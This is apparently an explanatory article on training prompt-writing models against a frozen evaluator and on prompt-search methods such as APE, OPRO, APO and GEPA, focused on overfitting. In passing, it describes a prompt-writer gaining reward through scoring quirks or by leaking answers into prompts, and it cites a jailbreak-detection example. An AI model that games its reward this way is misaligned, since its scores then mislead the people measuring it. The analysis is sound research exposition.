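# Training a model to write prompts for a frozen evaluator: how it works and how to stop it overfitting

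## Prompts, frozen models and the job of a prompt-writer

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a language model to get an answer. It usually combines an input, such as a film review or a maths question, with an instruction about what to do with that input. Improving the instruction without changing the model is called prompt engineering. People first did this by hand, and researchers have since passed much of it to language models. One way is to train a model, the *prompt-writer*, to write instructions for a second model, the *frozen evaluator*, which uses them to do the task. "Frozen" means that the second model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, stay the same throughout.

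One example task is labelling film reviews as positive or negative. A scoring rule gives one point if the evaluator's whole answer is the correct label, and zero otherwise. A person supplies a short instruction, the *base prompt*, which the prompt-writer has to improve. Here are a base prompt and two rewordings, with invented scores.

| Prompt | Correct out of 100 reviews (invented) |
|---|---|
| Base: "Is this film review positive or negative?" | 78 |
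| A: "Is this film review positive or negative? Reply with one word." | 90 |
| B: "Would this reviewer recommend the film? Reply 'positive' if so, 'negative' if not, and add nothing." | 94 |

Suppose the evaluator classified 90 reviews correctly under the base prompt but put 12 of those labels inside sentences, which the scoring rule counts as wrong. With rewording A, those 12 are scored as correct. With rewording B, they are too, and the evaluator also correctly classifies four more reviews, which open with complaints and end in praise.

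Real gaps between prompts can be smaller. In *PRL*, Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda (2025) tested two human-written instructions on SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences, with the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as evaluator. The instructions reached 92.70% and 95.77% accuracy, a difference of 3.07 points. Their trained prompt-writer reached 96.32%, averaged over three runs, only 0.55 points above the better human instruction.

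### Why wording changes a score

A language model turns its input into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and ends with a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Two prompts with the same meaning are still different strings, and they start from different numbers. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, examined what the layers do with that difference. Write $h_0$ and $h_1$ for the internal states that two such prompts produce, and $y$ for the correct next token. To a first approximation,

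$$|\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0)| \;\le\; \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|.$$

The left side is the change in the answer's log probability. The right side multiplies how steeply that log probability changes with the internal state by the distance between the two states. In an image classifier, Liu and Chu found that the layers mostly pull pictures of the same class together. In Llama3.2-3B, a small language model, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost nothing to about 70 across the layers, and the bound grew with it. The approximation is only good for states that are close together, so the formula does not reliably predict the size of the effect. Their intervention is better evidence, because forcing the distance to zero at a chosen layer made the model less sensitive to wording. None of their language models had more than four billion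 parameters.

Newer and larger models are still sensitive to changes in wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.38 percentage points on average, but it lowered the score of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, by 5.66 points. Typos and similar damage to words lowered the two models' scores by 6.49 and 9.32 points. These results are only indirect evidence of how much a prompt-writer could help, because a prompt-writer mostly changes the instruction rather than the question.

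Some of the reported effect comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma-2 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge under 12 prompt templates. When answers were scored by the probabilities the model gave to the options, accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another model judged whether the written answer matched the correct one in meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. A prompt-writer is rewarded for a higher score whether the gain comes from better answers or from the scoring method, so if the scoring rule is rigid, the easiest gains may lie in getting the evaluator to format its answers properly, as rewording A does.

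On some tasks, a better prompt can improve scores very little. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared prompts on the American law school admission test. Frontier models scored 97–99% with no prompt, with an expert persona or with a prescribed format, so a better prompt could add at most three points. Across 50 open models, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found lower sensitivity to the prompt in larger models, in fine-tuned ones, and where the prompt contained worked examples, though they measured changes inside the models rather than in their scores. Questions within a single benchmark also differ in how much the prompt matters. Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, kept only the training questions that their evaluator answered correctly more often under good prompts than under bad ones,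 which removed up to half of the data on some benchmarks.

### Why leave the weights alone

Users often cannot train the evaluator itself on the task instead of training a prompt-writer. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out that companies offer frontier models such as GPT-5 through an interface that accepts and returns text, without access to the weights. They call fine-tuning impossible in that situation. That is too strong where a vendor sells fine-tuning as a service, but even then the customer controls little of the process.

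Training a prompt-writer can also cost less than fine-tuning the evaluator, because the writer can be much smaller. Singhal and colleagues trained one with nine billion parameters, and its prompts also helped an evaluator with 120 billion. But every trial prompt has to go through the evaluator, which can cancel out the saving. Asawa and colleagues estimate that 200 examples, with 20 passes over them and eight attempts each, would take 32,000 calls to a frontier model and cost thousands of dollars. They instead trained the writer with a cheap evaluator, then used it with an expensive one. Freezing the evaluator also preserves its existing abilities, whereas fine-tuning it for one task can make it worse at others.

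Another reason to keep a model frozen is to measure it as it is. Fine-tuning produces a different model, whose score may reflect what the extra training taught it. A prompt can bring out an ability that the original model already has, which researchers call *elicitation*. The score still measures the original model, as long as the prompt does not contain the solution.

### Two models and a scoring rule

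In each round, the prompt-writer reads the base prompt and writes a new one. The evaluator receives the new prompt with a task input and produces an answer. The scoring rule compares that answer with the known solution and returns a number. That number, possibly with other terms added, becomes the *reward*, the quantity that training is meant to increase.

The evaluator is the model that does the task, which in the running example is labelling film reviews. It need not assess prompts directly, and it evaluates them only in the sense that its answers are better with some prompts than with others. *GPS* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2025) uses both an evaluator that answers and a separate model, called the Judge, that inspects the prompts. Other papers use different names. Singhal and colleagues pair an "advisor" with a "task model", while Asawa and colleagues call the advisor's partner a "student".

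The scoring rule is often a few lines of ordinary code, for example to check for the right label or run unit tests on a program. It matters as much as either model, so a score applies to a particular combination of prompt, evaluator and scoring rule. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Batorski and colleagues report that their method scored 86.15% when the evaluator could reason before giving its answer, but 29.30% when they accepted only a bare integer.

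### The objective

In words, the aim is to find the prompt under which the frozen evaluator's answers score best on average over all the inputs the task can present. Let $x$ be an input from the task's distribution $D$, let $y$ be an answer from the evaluator $\pi_E$, and let $R(x,y)$ be the score, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value of a prompt $p$ is

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E(\cdot \mid p,\,x)}\,[R(x,y)], \qquad p^{*} = \arg\max_{p} J(p).$$

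The outer average is over inputs, and the inner one is over the evaluator's answers, which can vary for the same input because a language model usually samples its words. If the 100 invented reviews were typical of all reviews, $J$ would be about 0.78 for the base prompt and 0.94 for rewording B.

Search methods such as APE and OPRO go after $p^{*}$ directly: an untrained model proposes instructions, and the method keeps the ones that score highest. Training a prompt-writer changes what varies. Let $\theta$ stand for the writer's weights and $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid b)$ for its probability distribution over prompts once it has read the base prompt $b$. Training then looks for

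$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid b)}\,[J(p)].$$

*p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the problem in these two steps. Both maximize the same quantity. A writer that put all its probability on $p^{*}$ would reach the same maximum, and no writer can exceed it. The second form is more practical because the writer's weights are continuous, so training can adjust them in small steps, which isn't possible with a prompt, which is a string of words.

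### One prompt for the task or one for each input

The formulas so far describe a *task-level prompt*, a single text that serves every input. PRL works this way, and once training ends the user needs only the finished prompt. A *per-sample prompt* is new for each input. The prompt-writer then sees, besides the base prompt, the particular input that the evaluator is about to receive, which is the *observation*. The objective changes accordingly:

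$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid b,\,x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E(\cdot \mid p,\,x)}\,[R(x,y)].$$

For the review "Slow to start, but I was sorry when it ended", a per-sample prompt could tell the evaluator to give more weight to the second half. That advice would be pointless for a review that praises the film throughout.

Whether such tailoring is worthwhile depends on how often the best wording differs between inputs. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured this with several templates for each of 11 datasets. If the templates ranked in the same order for every input, that ranking would explain all the variation that wording causes. On average, a fixed ranking did not explain 54% of the variation on individual examples. The unexplained share was above 70% on some language-inference data and about 15% on HellaSwag,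 a sentence-completion test, where a few templates were bad for every input.

This supports per-sample prompts, with reservations. Sadrieh fine-tuned the models himself, and none had more than eight billion parameters. Within the Qwen family, the share fell from 66% in the smallest model to 41% in the largest. Even when some template would have worked better on a given review, a prompt-writer may not be able to tell in advance which one. A per-sample writer also has to run again for every question, and Singhal and colleagues chose a task-level design to avoid that.

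### Learning from rewards, and learning too much from them

In supervised learning, a model sees the correct output for each example, and training makes that output more probable. Nobody has a collection of ideal prompts to copy, so a prompt-writer is trained with reinforcement learning, which uses scores for the model's own attempts. The writer samples several prompts, the evaluator runs with each one, and the scoring rule gives each prompt a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the writer's weights so that prompts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. If the writer sampled the three prompts in the table, the average reward would be about 87, and the update would favour A and B over the base prompt. GRPO, the usual algorithm in this work, compares prompts within a group in this way. The update uses the writer's probabilities and the reward for each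 prompt, but doesn't require access to the evaluator's internals, so the method works on a model that its user can only query.

Overfitting means that a model or prompt does well on the examples that shaped it but less well on new ones. It arises here because $J(p)$ is an average over every input the task could present, which nobody can compute exactly, so training averages over a few inputs instead. Singhal and colleagues, for instance, reward a prompt for its accuracy on the ten questions they showed the writer. Suppose a writer sees only the review about the slow start, which is positive, and produces the instruction "Label reviews that mention a slow start as positive". The prompt gets that review right but could score 55 out of 100 on the rest (again, an invented figure). That would be a failure for a task-level prompt, but a per-sample prompt is used on only one input, so it may be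 useless elsewhere and still do its job. In the per-sample case, the writer's way of writing prompts has to carry over to new inputs. This can also go wrong, because a writer that sees the question may solve it and put the answer into the prompt, a fault known as answer leakage.

To detect overfitting, researchers divide their data into three sets. They use *training data* to compute the rewards that update the prompt-writer's weights. They use *validation data*, which are kept out of those updates, to choose between candidates. Batorski and colleagues, for example, regularly sample prompts during training, score them on a validation set and keep the best one so far. That prompt was partly lucky, so its validation score tends to overstate its quality. Researchers therefore compute the final score on *test data*, which they use for neither training nor selection. A good test score is stronger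 evidence against overfitting when the test data differ more from the training data. Gao and colleagues train on questions from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and test on questions from the following year. Batorski and Swoboda test on different kinds of task. Their prompt-writer trains on mathematics, logical reasoning and programming, and is tested on writing prompts for summarising dialogues, simplifying sentences and classifying text.

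## Searching for prompts with an untrained model

Prompts can also improve without any training. One language model, the *proposer*, suggests prompts, and the frozen evaluator tries them on labelled examples. An ordinary program keeps a list of the candidates and their scores. Both models stay fixed (they can be the same model), so only the list changes. Later prompts improve on earlier ones because the program drops weak candidates or shows the proposer what has worked or failed so far.

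### APE: propose, score and select

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simple version called Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). It starts from examples of the task and needs no base prompt. The proposer is given a few inputs with their correct outputs, such as film reviews with their labels, and must infer the instruction that would produce those outputs. Sampling the proposer many times produces a pool of different instructions.

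The evaluator then answers training questions under each instruction. Zhou and colleagues considered two scores, the share of correct answers and the log probability that the evaluator assigns to the correct answer. The log probability can separate two poor instructions even when the evaluator gets every question wrong under both. Scoring the whole pool on all the training data would take a lot of compute, so APE tests every instruction on a small subset and tests only the promising ones on more questions. It then runs the last few on the full training set and returns the one with the highest score.

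APE can also search near its best candidates by prompting the proposer for variations with the same meaning and scoring them. This raised the overall quality of the pool, but the top instruction tended to stay the same, so Zhou and colleagues left the step out by default.

With InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, APE produced instructions that matched or beat human ones on all 24 small language tasks tested. The interquartile mean, an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, was 0.810 for APE and 0.749 for the human prompts. On 21 harder tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, APE did at least as well as people on 17. It also beat an earlier method that took a model's instruction without testing alternatives on all 24 of the small tasks, so selection accounted for much of the benefit.

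Selection can also fit a prompt too closely to the conditions it was tested under. On three of the 24 tasks, adding worked examples after APE's instruction made the evaluator do worse. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the search had fitted those instructions to a setting without examples.

### OPRO: showing the proposer its past scores

In APE, the proposer never receives scores. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), which includes scores in the proposer's prompt. In each round, the proposer receives a *meta-prompt*, a prompt for generating prompts. It lists the best 20 instructions so far with their training accuracies, from worst to best, then gives three training questions with answers and requests a new instruction that scores as high as possible. The proposer responds eight times, the evaluator scores the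 results, and the program updates the list. By default, this repeats for 200 rounds. For the film reviews, the list would show the base prompt at 78 and the two rewordings at 90 and 94, and a proposer could infer that fixing the answer's format helps.

The best-known result is on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With Google's PaLM 2-L as evaluator, OPRO found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2%. The standard human phrase, "Let's think step by step", scored 71.8%. A phrase that APE had found with an older evaluator scored only 58.8%, so a prompt found with one model can work poorly with another. On BIG-Bench Hard, OPRO's instructions beat the human phrase by more than five points on 19 of the 23 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with a second evaluator.

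Yang and colleagues also tested whether the rounds were necessary. When the proposer wrote 50 instructions at once, none beat the starting prompt, "Let's solve the problem", which had a test accuracy of 60.8%. The normal procedure reached 76.3% within six rounds, after at most 48 proposals. APE, by contrast, found that further rounds added little. The results probably differ because APE asked only for paraphrases, while OPRO let the meaning change and showed the proposer which changes had raised the score. OPRO did worse when the meta-prompt left out either the scores or the example questions.

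The instructions overfitted on BIG-Bench Hard, where Yang and colleagues report that training accuracy was often 5% to 20% higher than test accuracy. Each task has at most 250 examples, and they scored prompts on a fifth of these, or about 50. If a prompt's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on 50 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 50} \approx 0.057$, or nearly six percentage points. Picking the top scorer from hundreds of candidates therefore favours prompts that scored well by luck. On GSM8K, where they scored prompts on about 260 questions, the accuracy of the instruction "Let's do the math!" fell only from 78.2% in training to 76.3% in the test.

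By default, Yang and colleagues did not set aside a validation set. When they did, validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy. They argue that overfitting does little harm if all candidates overfit by a similar amount, because the best prompt in training is then still the best on new questions. That argument is reasonable for short, general phrases, but less safe for methods that write long prompts full of details from particular examples.

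### Critiques as directions for editing

A score shows that a prompt failed, but not why. Yang and colleagues tried including wrongly answered questions in the meta-prompt, but this worked no better than including random ones. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) added a separate step to diagnose errors. Their method, APO (also called ProTeGi), runs the current prompt on 64 training examples and collects the errors in groups of four. For each group, a language model writes reasons why the prompt could have caused the errors. In separate calls, the model then edits the prompt to address one of those reasons and paraphrases the result.

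APO keeps the best four prompts after each step and expands all of them, which is called beam search. To choose the four with less testing, it uses a bandit algorithm, which tests the candidates that look good so far on more questions. Pryzant and colleagues call the critiques "gradients", after the numbers a training algorithm uses to decide how to change a model's weights. The comparison is loose, and *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) rejects it. A critique doesn't measure how much an edit would change the score, so the evaluator still has to test each edit.

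On four classification tasks, APO improved on the starting prompts by 15.3% on average and on an APE-style search by 3.9%. Test scores peaked after about three steps, which Pryzant and colleagues attributed to overfitting or to the search getting stuck. In one of their examples, the task was to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around an AI system's safeguards. The evaluator had missed a user who asked about child grooming techniques for a "school project". The critique was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks, so the edited prompt asked whether a message was related to child grooming. The new prompt gets that example right but no longer detects jailbreaks in general, a failure that only a test on other examples can expose.

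*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended written critiques to systems that chain several model calls. Suppose one call writes a search query and another answers from the results. TextGrad turns a critique of the answer into a critique of the query, and then into a critique of the prompt behind the query. Each link adds at most one model call per round.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested TextGrad on ordinary prompts by having GPT-4o criticise and rewrite instructions for the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Twelve rounds with three examples each raised accuracy from 77.8% to 91.9% on an object-counting task and from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K. A competing method that put eight worked examples into the prompt reached 84.9% and 81.1%. Besides using those 36 training examples, TextGrad ran each new prompt on a validation set before accepting it. For object counting, that set had 100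 questions, so the twelve rounds required another 1,200 evaluator answers. TextGrad also revises only one prompt throughout, as *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) points out, so it has no second candidate to fall back on.

### Evolutionary edits

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, kept a population of prompts, some by people and some by a model, and had a language model breed new ones. In the genetic version, the program draws two parents, each with probability

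$$p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of prompt $i$ and $N$ is the size of the population. The language model combines the two parents and then alters the result. With the invented film-review scores of 78, 90 and 94, the probabilities would be 30%, 34% and 36%, so the draw barely favours the best prompt. Most of the pressure comes afterwards, when $N$ new prompts compete with the $N$ old ones for $N$ places.

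A second version, differential evolution, changes only the parts where two prompts differ, since wording that good prompts share is probably worth keeping. It then combines the changed parts with the best prompt so far. With the seven-billion-parameter model Alpaca as evaluator, this version averaged 77.05% on seven classification tasks, against 73.80% for APE and 71.07% for human instructions. On BIG-Bench Hard, its gain over a human phrase averaged 3.5%, with a maximum of 25%.

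EvoPrompt's results depend on its starting population of prompts. Yang and colleagues found that it lowered GSM8K scores when it started from two generic phrases, and they attributed this to the lack of task examples in its requests to the proposer. On another task, with more specific starting prompts, the differential version improved scores. Yang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but Guo and colleagues, who developed EvoPrompt, also got slightly lower scores when they started from the ten worst prompts available.

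### GEPA: reading failures and keeping specialists

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combined written diagnosis with evolution. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) divides its labelled data into one set for feedback and another for selection. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a prompt from the pool and run it on three feedback examples.
2. Show a language model the prompt, the full record of those runs and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents that a search missed. Ask for a better prompt.
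3. Run the new prompt on the same three examples, and discard it unless the score improves.
4. Score a surviving prompt on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

The choice in step 1 is unusual. Suppose rewording B labels 94 of the film reviews correctly but misses every sarcastic one, while another prompt labels only 85 correctly, including the sarcastic ones. A search that develops only the prompt with the best average would ignore the second prompt. GEPA compares scores on each example separately, keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one, and removes those that another prompt dominates. It then picks at random from the remaining prompts, with each prompt's probability proportional to the number of examples on which it is best. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) notes that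 this keeps specialist prompts available.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule on four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, leaving the rest of GEPA unchanged. The average gain over the starting prompts was 12.44 points with GEPA's rule, 6.05 with a greedy search that always developed the best prompt, and 5.11 with beam search. Pryzant and colleagues had found beam search better than greedy search, so which of the two works better seems to depend on the task and the rest of the method.

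GEPA is best known for its comparison with reinforcement learning. Agrawal and colleagues used GRPO to train the weights of Qwen3 8B, the model that does the task. They were therefore comparing better prompts with fine-tuning, and didn't test a trained prompt-writer. They measured how much work each method required in rollouts. A rollout is one run of the system on one example, including scoring, and they gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts on each benchmark.

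| Benchmark | Starting prompts | GRPO on the weights | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (exact constraints on the output) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting help without leaking private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
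| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six benchmarks and lost on AIME-2025 by about two questions out of 30. The paper's headline figure, "up to 35x fewer rollouts", comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts but continued searching until 3,593. Counting all the rollouts in each search, GEPA used about a sixth as many as GRPO on average. Most of GEPA's rollouts only scored candidate prompts on the selection set.

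The GRPO runs were also short compared with some projects Agrawal and colleagues cite, which use hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Most of the runs trained only a small set of added weights, although fine-tuning the whole model on a version of HoVer left a similar gap between GRPO and prompt rewriting. The results show that rewriting prompts with a few thousand rollouts can improve performance more than fine-tuning a small model with 24,000, but they leave open which approach works better with a much larger budget.

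Prompt search also works on models whose weights are closed. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average over the same benchmarks from 53.03 to 65.22, compared with 59.14 for TextGrad. The six searches cost $86 in total. *ESPO* (2026), which proposes a newer search method, still describes GEPA's results as state of the art.

GEPA can overfit too. It instructs the model writing a new prompt to include "niche and domain specific factual information", and one of its HotpotQA prompts contains a sample query about the population of Madeira in 2011. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran GEPA on two successive groups of tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, mostly through the addition of named lessons from individual tasks. After the first group, the prompt appeared to contain hardcoded details of those tasks, which fits the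 study's finding of negative transfer, where learning from some tasks harms performance on others.

### What a search remembers and what training keeps

Let $M_t$ be everything a search has stored after $t$ rounds, and let $q$ be the proposer's probability distribution over prompts. Let $r_t$ be the score of prompt $p_t$. A search works like this:

$$p_t \sim q(\cdot \mid M_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = \text{update}(M_t,\, p_t,\, r_t).$$

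The distribution $q$ never changes, only the text it receives. Training a prompt-writer on a base prompt $b$ changes the weights $\theta$ instead:

$$p_t \sim \pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot \mid b), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \text{update}(\theta_t,\, p_t,\, r_t).$$

| Method | What it carries into the next round |
|---|---|
| APE | The best instructions, if it resamples at all |
| OPRO | The 20 best prompts with their scores |
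| APO | Four prompts; it writes new critiques at each step |
| TextGrad | One prompt, optionally with earlier versions |
| EvoPrompt | A fixed number of prompts with their scores |
| GEPA | Every accepted prompt, with its parents and its score on each example |
| Trained prompt-writer | Changed weights |

A search stores what it has found as text, so a person can read it, correct it or give it to a different proposer. That text has to fit in the proposer's context window, which is why OPRO lists only the best prompts. The search also doesn't improve the proposer itself. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, the best instruction GPT-4 wrote for PaLM 2-L scored 74.5%, while the best from a version of PaLM 2-L scored 80.2%. A generally capable model won't necessarily produce the wording that suits a particular evaluator. Training can store what works in the writer's weights, whereas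 each new search has to find it again.

A search starts over on each new task and needs labelled examples to score its candidate prompts. The number of evaluator answers it uses varies widely. OPRO's original GSM8K setting allows 1,600 prompts, each scored on about 260 questions, for a total of roughly 400,000 answers. Later users often run smaller searches. *Generalizable Self-Evolving Memory for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2026) ran OPRO as a baseline for 20 rounds, or 160 prompts.

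A trained writer saves money only if it works on new tasks without retraining. PRL trains for one task at a time, so each new task needs another training run. GPS aims for a writer that works across tasks, which could produce a prompt for a new task without any search or labelled examples. If training takes $C_T$ model calls and one search takes $C_S$, training uses fewer calls overall after about $C_T / C_S$ tasks. Asawa and colleagues estimate that training an advisor takes 32,000 calls, and GEPA averages 3,936 rollouts, so the break-even point is about eight tasks. This is a rough guide because one GEPA rollout can involve several model calls. The calculation also assumes that both methods produce equally good prompts, and it leaves out the extra call that a per-sample writer makes for every input.

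## Setting up the training loop

PRL, the task-level method described earlier, trains its writer with a simple loop. Later systems mostly use the same loop but change the writer's input, or continue to run the writer after training ends.

### One step of PRL

In PRL, the prompt-writer and the frozen evaluator both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the film reviews, Batorski and colleagues repeat these steps:

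1. A program draws a batch of labelled reviews from the training data.
2. The writer receives a fixed message, which asks it to refine a base prompt for another model and then gives the base prompt. It samples four outputs, each with some reasoning between one pair of markers and a finished prompt between another.
3. The program extracts the four finished prompts and drops the reasoning, so the evaluator never sees it.
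4. The evaluator labels every review in the batch under each prompt. The average score becomes the main part of that prompt's reward, and a smaller part depends on whether the writer used the markers correctly.
5. The training algorithm changes the writer's weights to make outputs like the better ones more likely. The evaluator's weights stay the same.

All four prompts are scored on the same reviews, so a hard batch lowers all four rewards and the comparison stays fair. The writer's input never includes a review. Beyond what the base prompt mentions, the writer learns about the data and the evaluator only from the reward, which is one number per prompt.

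### How GRPO turns rewards into an update

A reward of 1.4 is good news if the writer usually gets 1.0 and bad news if it usually gets 1.8, so the algorithm needs a baseline. An older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network to predict the reward, and that network is typically about as large as the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced GRPO to avoid this expense. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same input and uses the group's own average as the baseline. If the group has $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of output $i$ is

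$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the batch is a single positive review. PRL gives one point if the evaluator's answer is an allowed label and another if the label is correct. Four prompts might lead to these answers:

| Evaluator's answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "positive" | 2 | 1.41 |
| "negative" | 1 | 0 |
| "negative" | 1 | 0 |
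| "This review is positive." | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(1+0+0+1)/4} \approx 0.71$, so the best prompt's advantage is $1/0.71 \approx 1.41$. Some programs divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ in the standard deviation, which would make the advantage about 1.22. The two middle prompts score exactly the mean, so their advantage is 0 and this group gives no reason to make them more or less likely.

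If all four rewards were equal, every advantage would be zero and the writer would learn nothing, whether the evaluator was always right or always wrong. (*OR Else* (2026) explains that a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Questions that the evaluator answers equally well under any prompt are therefore useless for training. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the advantages either, so the points for correct markers have no effect once all four outputs earn them.

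Dividing by the standard deviation makes a group of nearly equal prompts push the weights as hard as a group with a clear winner. Rewards of 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99, for example, produce the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias and a 2025 proposal to leave the division out. However, inputs on which only a few attempts succeed then count for less, although they can be valuable to learn from. Leaving the division out still seems fairly well justified for prompt-writers, because small gaps between prompts are often due to chance. In *Prompt-MII*, Xiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation.

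The update uses the advantages to make some outputs more likely and others less. But the outputs came from the writer's old weights, and their rewards become a poor guide once the writer has changed much. GRPO therefore limits the change, using a rule it shares with PPO. Let $o_{i,t}$ be token $t$ of output $i$, and let $b$ be the base prompt. The ratio of the token's new probability to its old one is

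$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid b,\, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_{i,t} \mid b,\, o_{i,<t})}.$$

Each token then contributes the term

$$\min\big[\rho_{i,t}\,A_i,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big].$$

Training maximises the average of these terms, first over the tokens of each output and then over the outputs, usually minus a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. PRL sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.2, so if a token had a probability of 0.10 and its output has a positive advantage, the objective rises with the token's probability up to 0.12 and is flat after that. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower the probability ends at 0.08. Updates for other tokens can still move the probability past these limits, because the same weights determine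 every token's probability.

Clipping only matters when the algorithm makes several updates from the same batch, because at the first update the old and new weights are identical and every ratio is 1. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch. Asawa and colleagues split each batch of 16 inputs into groups of four, which allows four updates. Xiao and colleagues raise the upper limit on the ratio to 1.4 and keep the lower one at 0.8, which lets an unusual wording that worked gain probability faster.

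Every token of an output, including the reasoning, gets the same advantage. If a prompt has one helpful sentence and one harmful one, their effects can't be separated within a single group. That takes many steps in which the sentences appear in different combinations. Because the objective averages over the tokens of each output, each token in a bad 400-token output is penalised half as much as each token in an equally bad 200-token output, which can favour length. *OR Else* points to Dr. GRPO, a variant that corrects a bias towards longer responses.

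### Reasoning and invented examples in PRL

Batorski and colleagues tested whether the reasoning helps by training a second writer to produce its prompt directly, without reasoning first. On SUBJ, a task in which the evaluator labels sentences as subjective or objective, accuracy was 75.05% with reasoning and 60.12% without it, each with an uncertainty of about 1.6 points. Two human-written instructions scored 57.95% and 68.10%, so the trained writer without reasoning did worse than the better human instruction.

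The effect is large, but it was measured only on SUBJ, which is unusually sensitive to the wording of the instruction. The two human instructions differ by ten points there and by only three on the film reviews of SST-2, so other tasks would probably lose less without reasoning. The experiment also doesn't show why reasoning helps. It may let the writer plan the prompt, or it may make the four outputs more varied, which would give GRPO more to compare.

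PRL's prompts also began to include worked examples during training. In one run on film reviews, the best prompts after 100 and 500 steps contained only instructions. By step 1,200, the best prompt also had two short labeled reviews, one of them "The acting was superb, and the plot was engaging." The writer could not have copied these from its input, which contains no reviews, and no term in the reward directly favors examples. Examples became more common because prompts that contained them led to more correct answers and so received higher advantages.

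When Batorski and colleagues deleted the examples from finished prompts, accuracy fell from 77.95% to 66.75% on SUBJ and by 0.35 to 1.38 points on three sentiment datasets. Deletion is a harsh test because the rest of the prompt developed alongside the examples, and a writer that had never used examples might have found better instructions. The writer's prompts for summarising chat dialogues consistently had no examples.

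### What the writer reads

If the prompt-writing model reads only a base prompt, its input contains little it could copy and nothing it could leak into the prompts it writes. Users can also run it without any special input, although training still requires labelled data for the rewards. The wording of the base prompt seems to matter little. Batorski and colleagues started one SUBJ run from a human instruction and another from a prompt that PRL had already optimised, and the results were 78.55% and 78.25% respectively. Replacing the base prompt with better ones during training did not help either.

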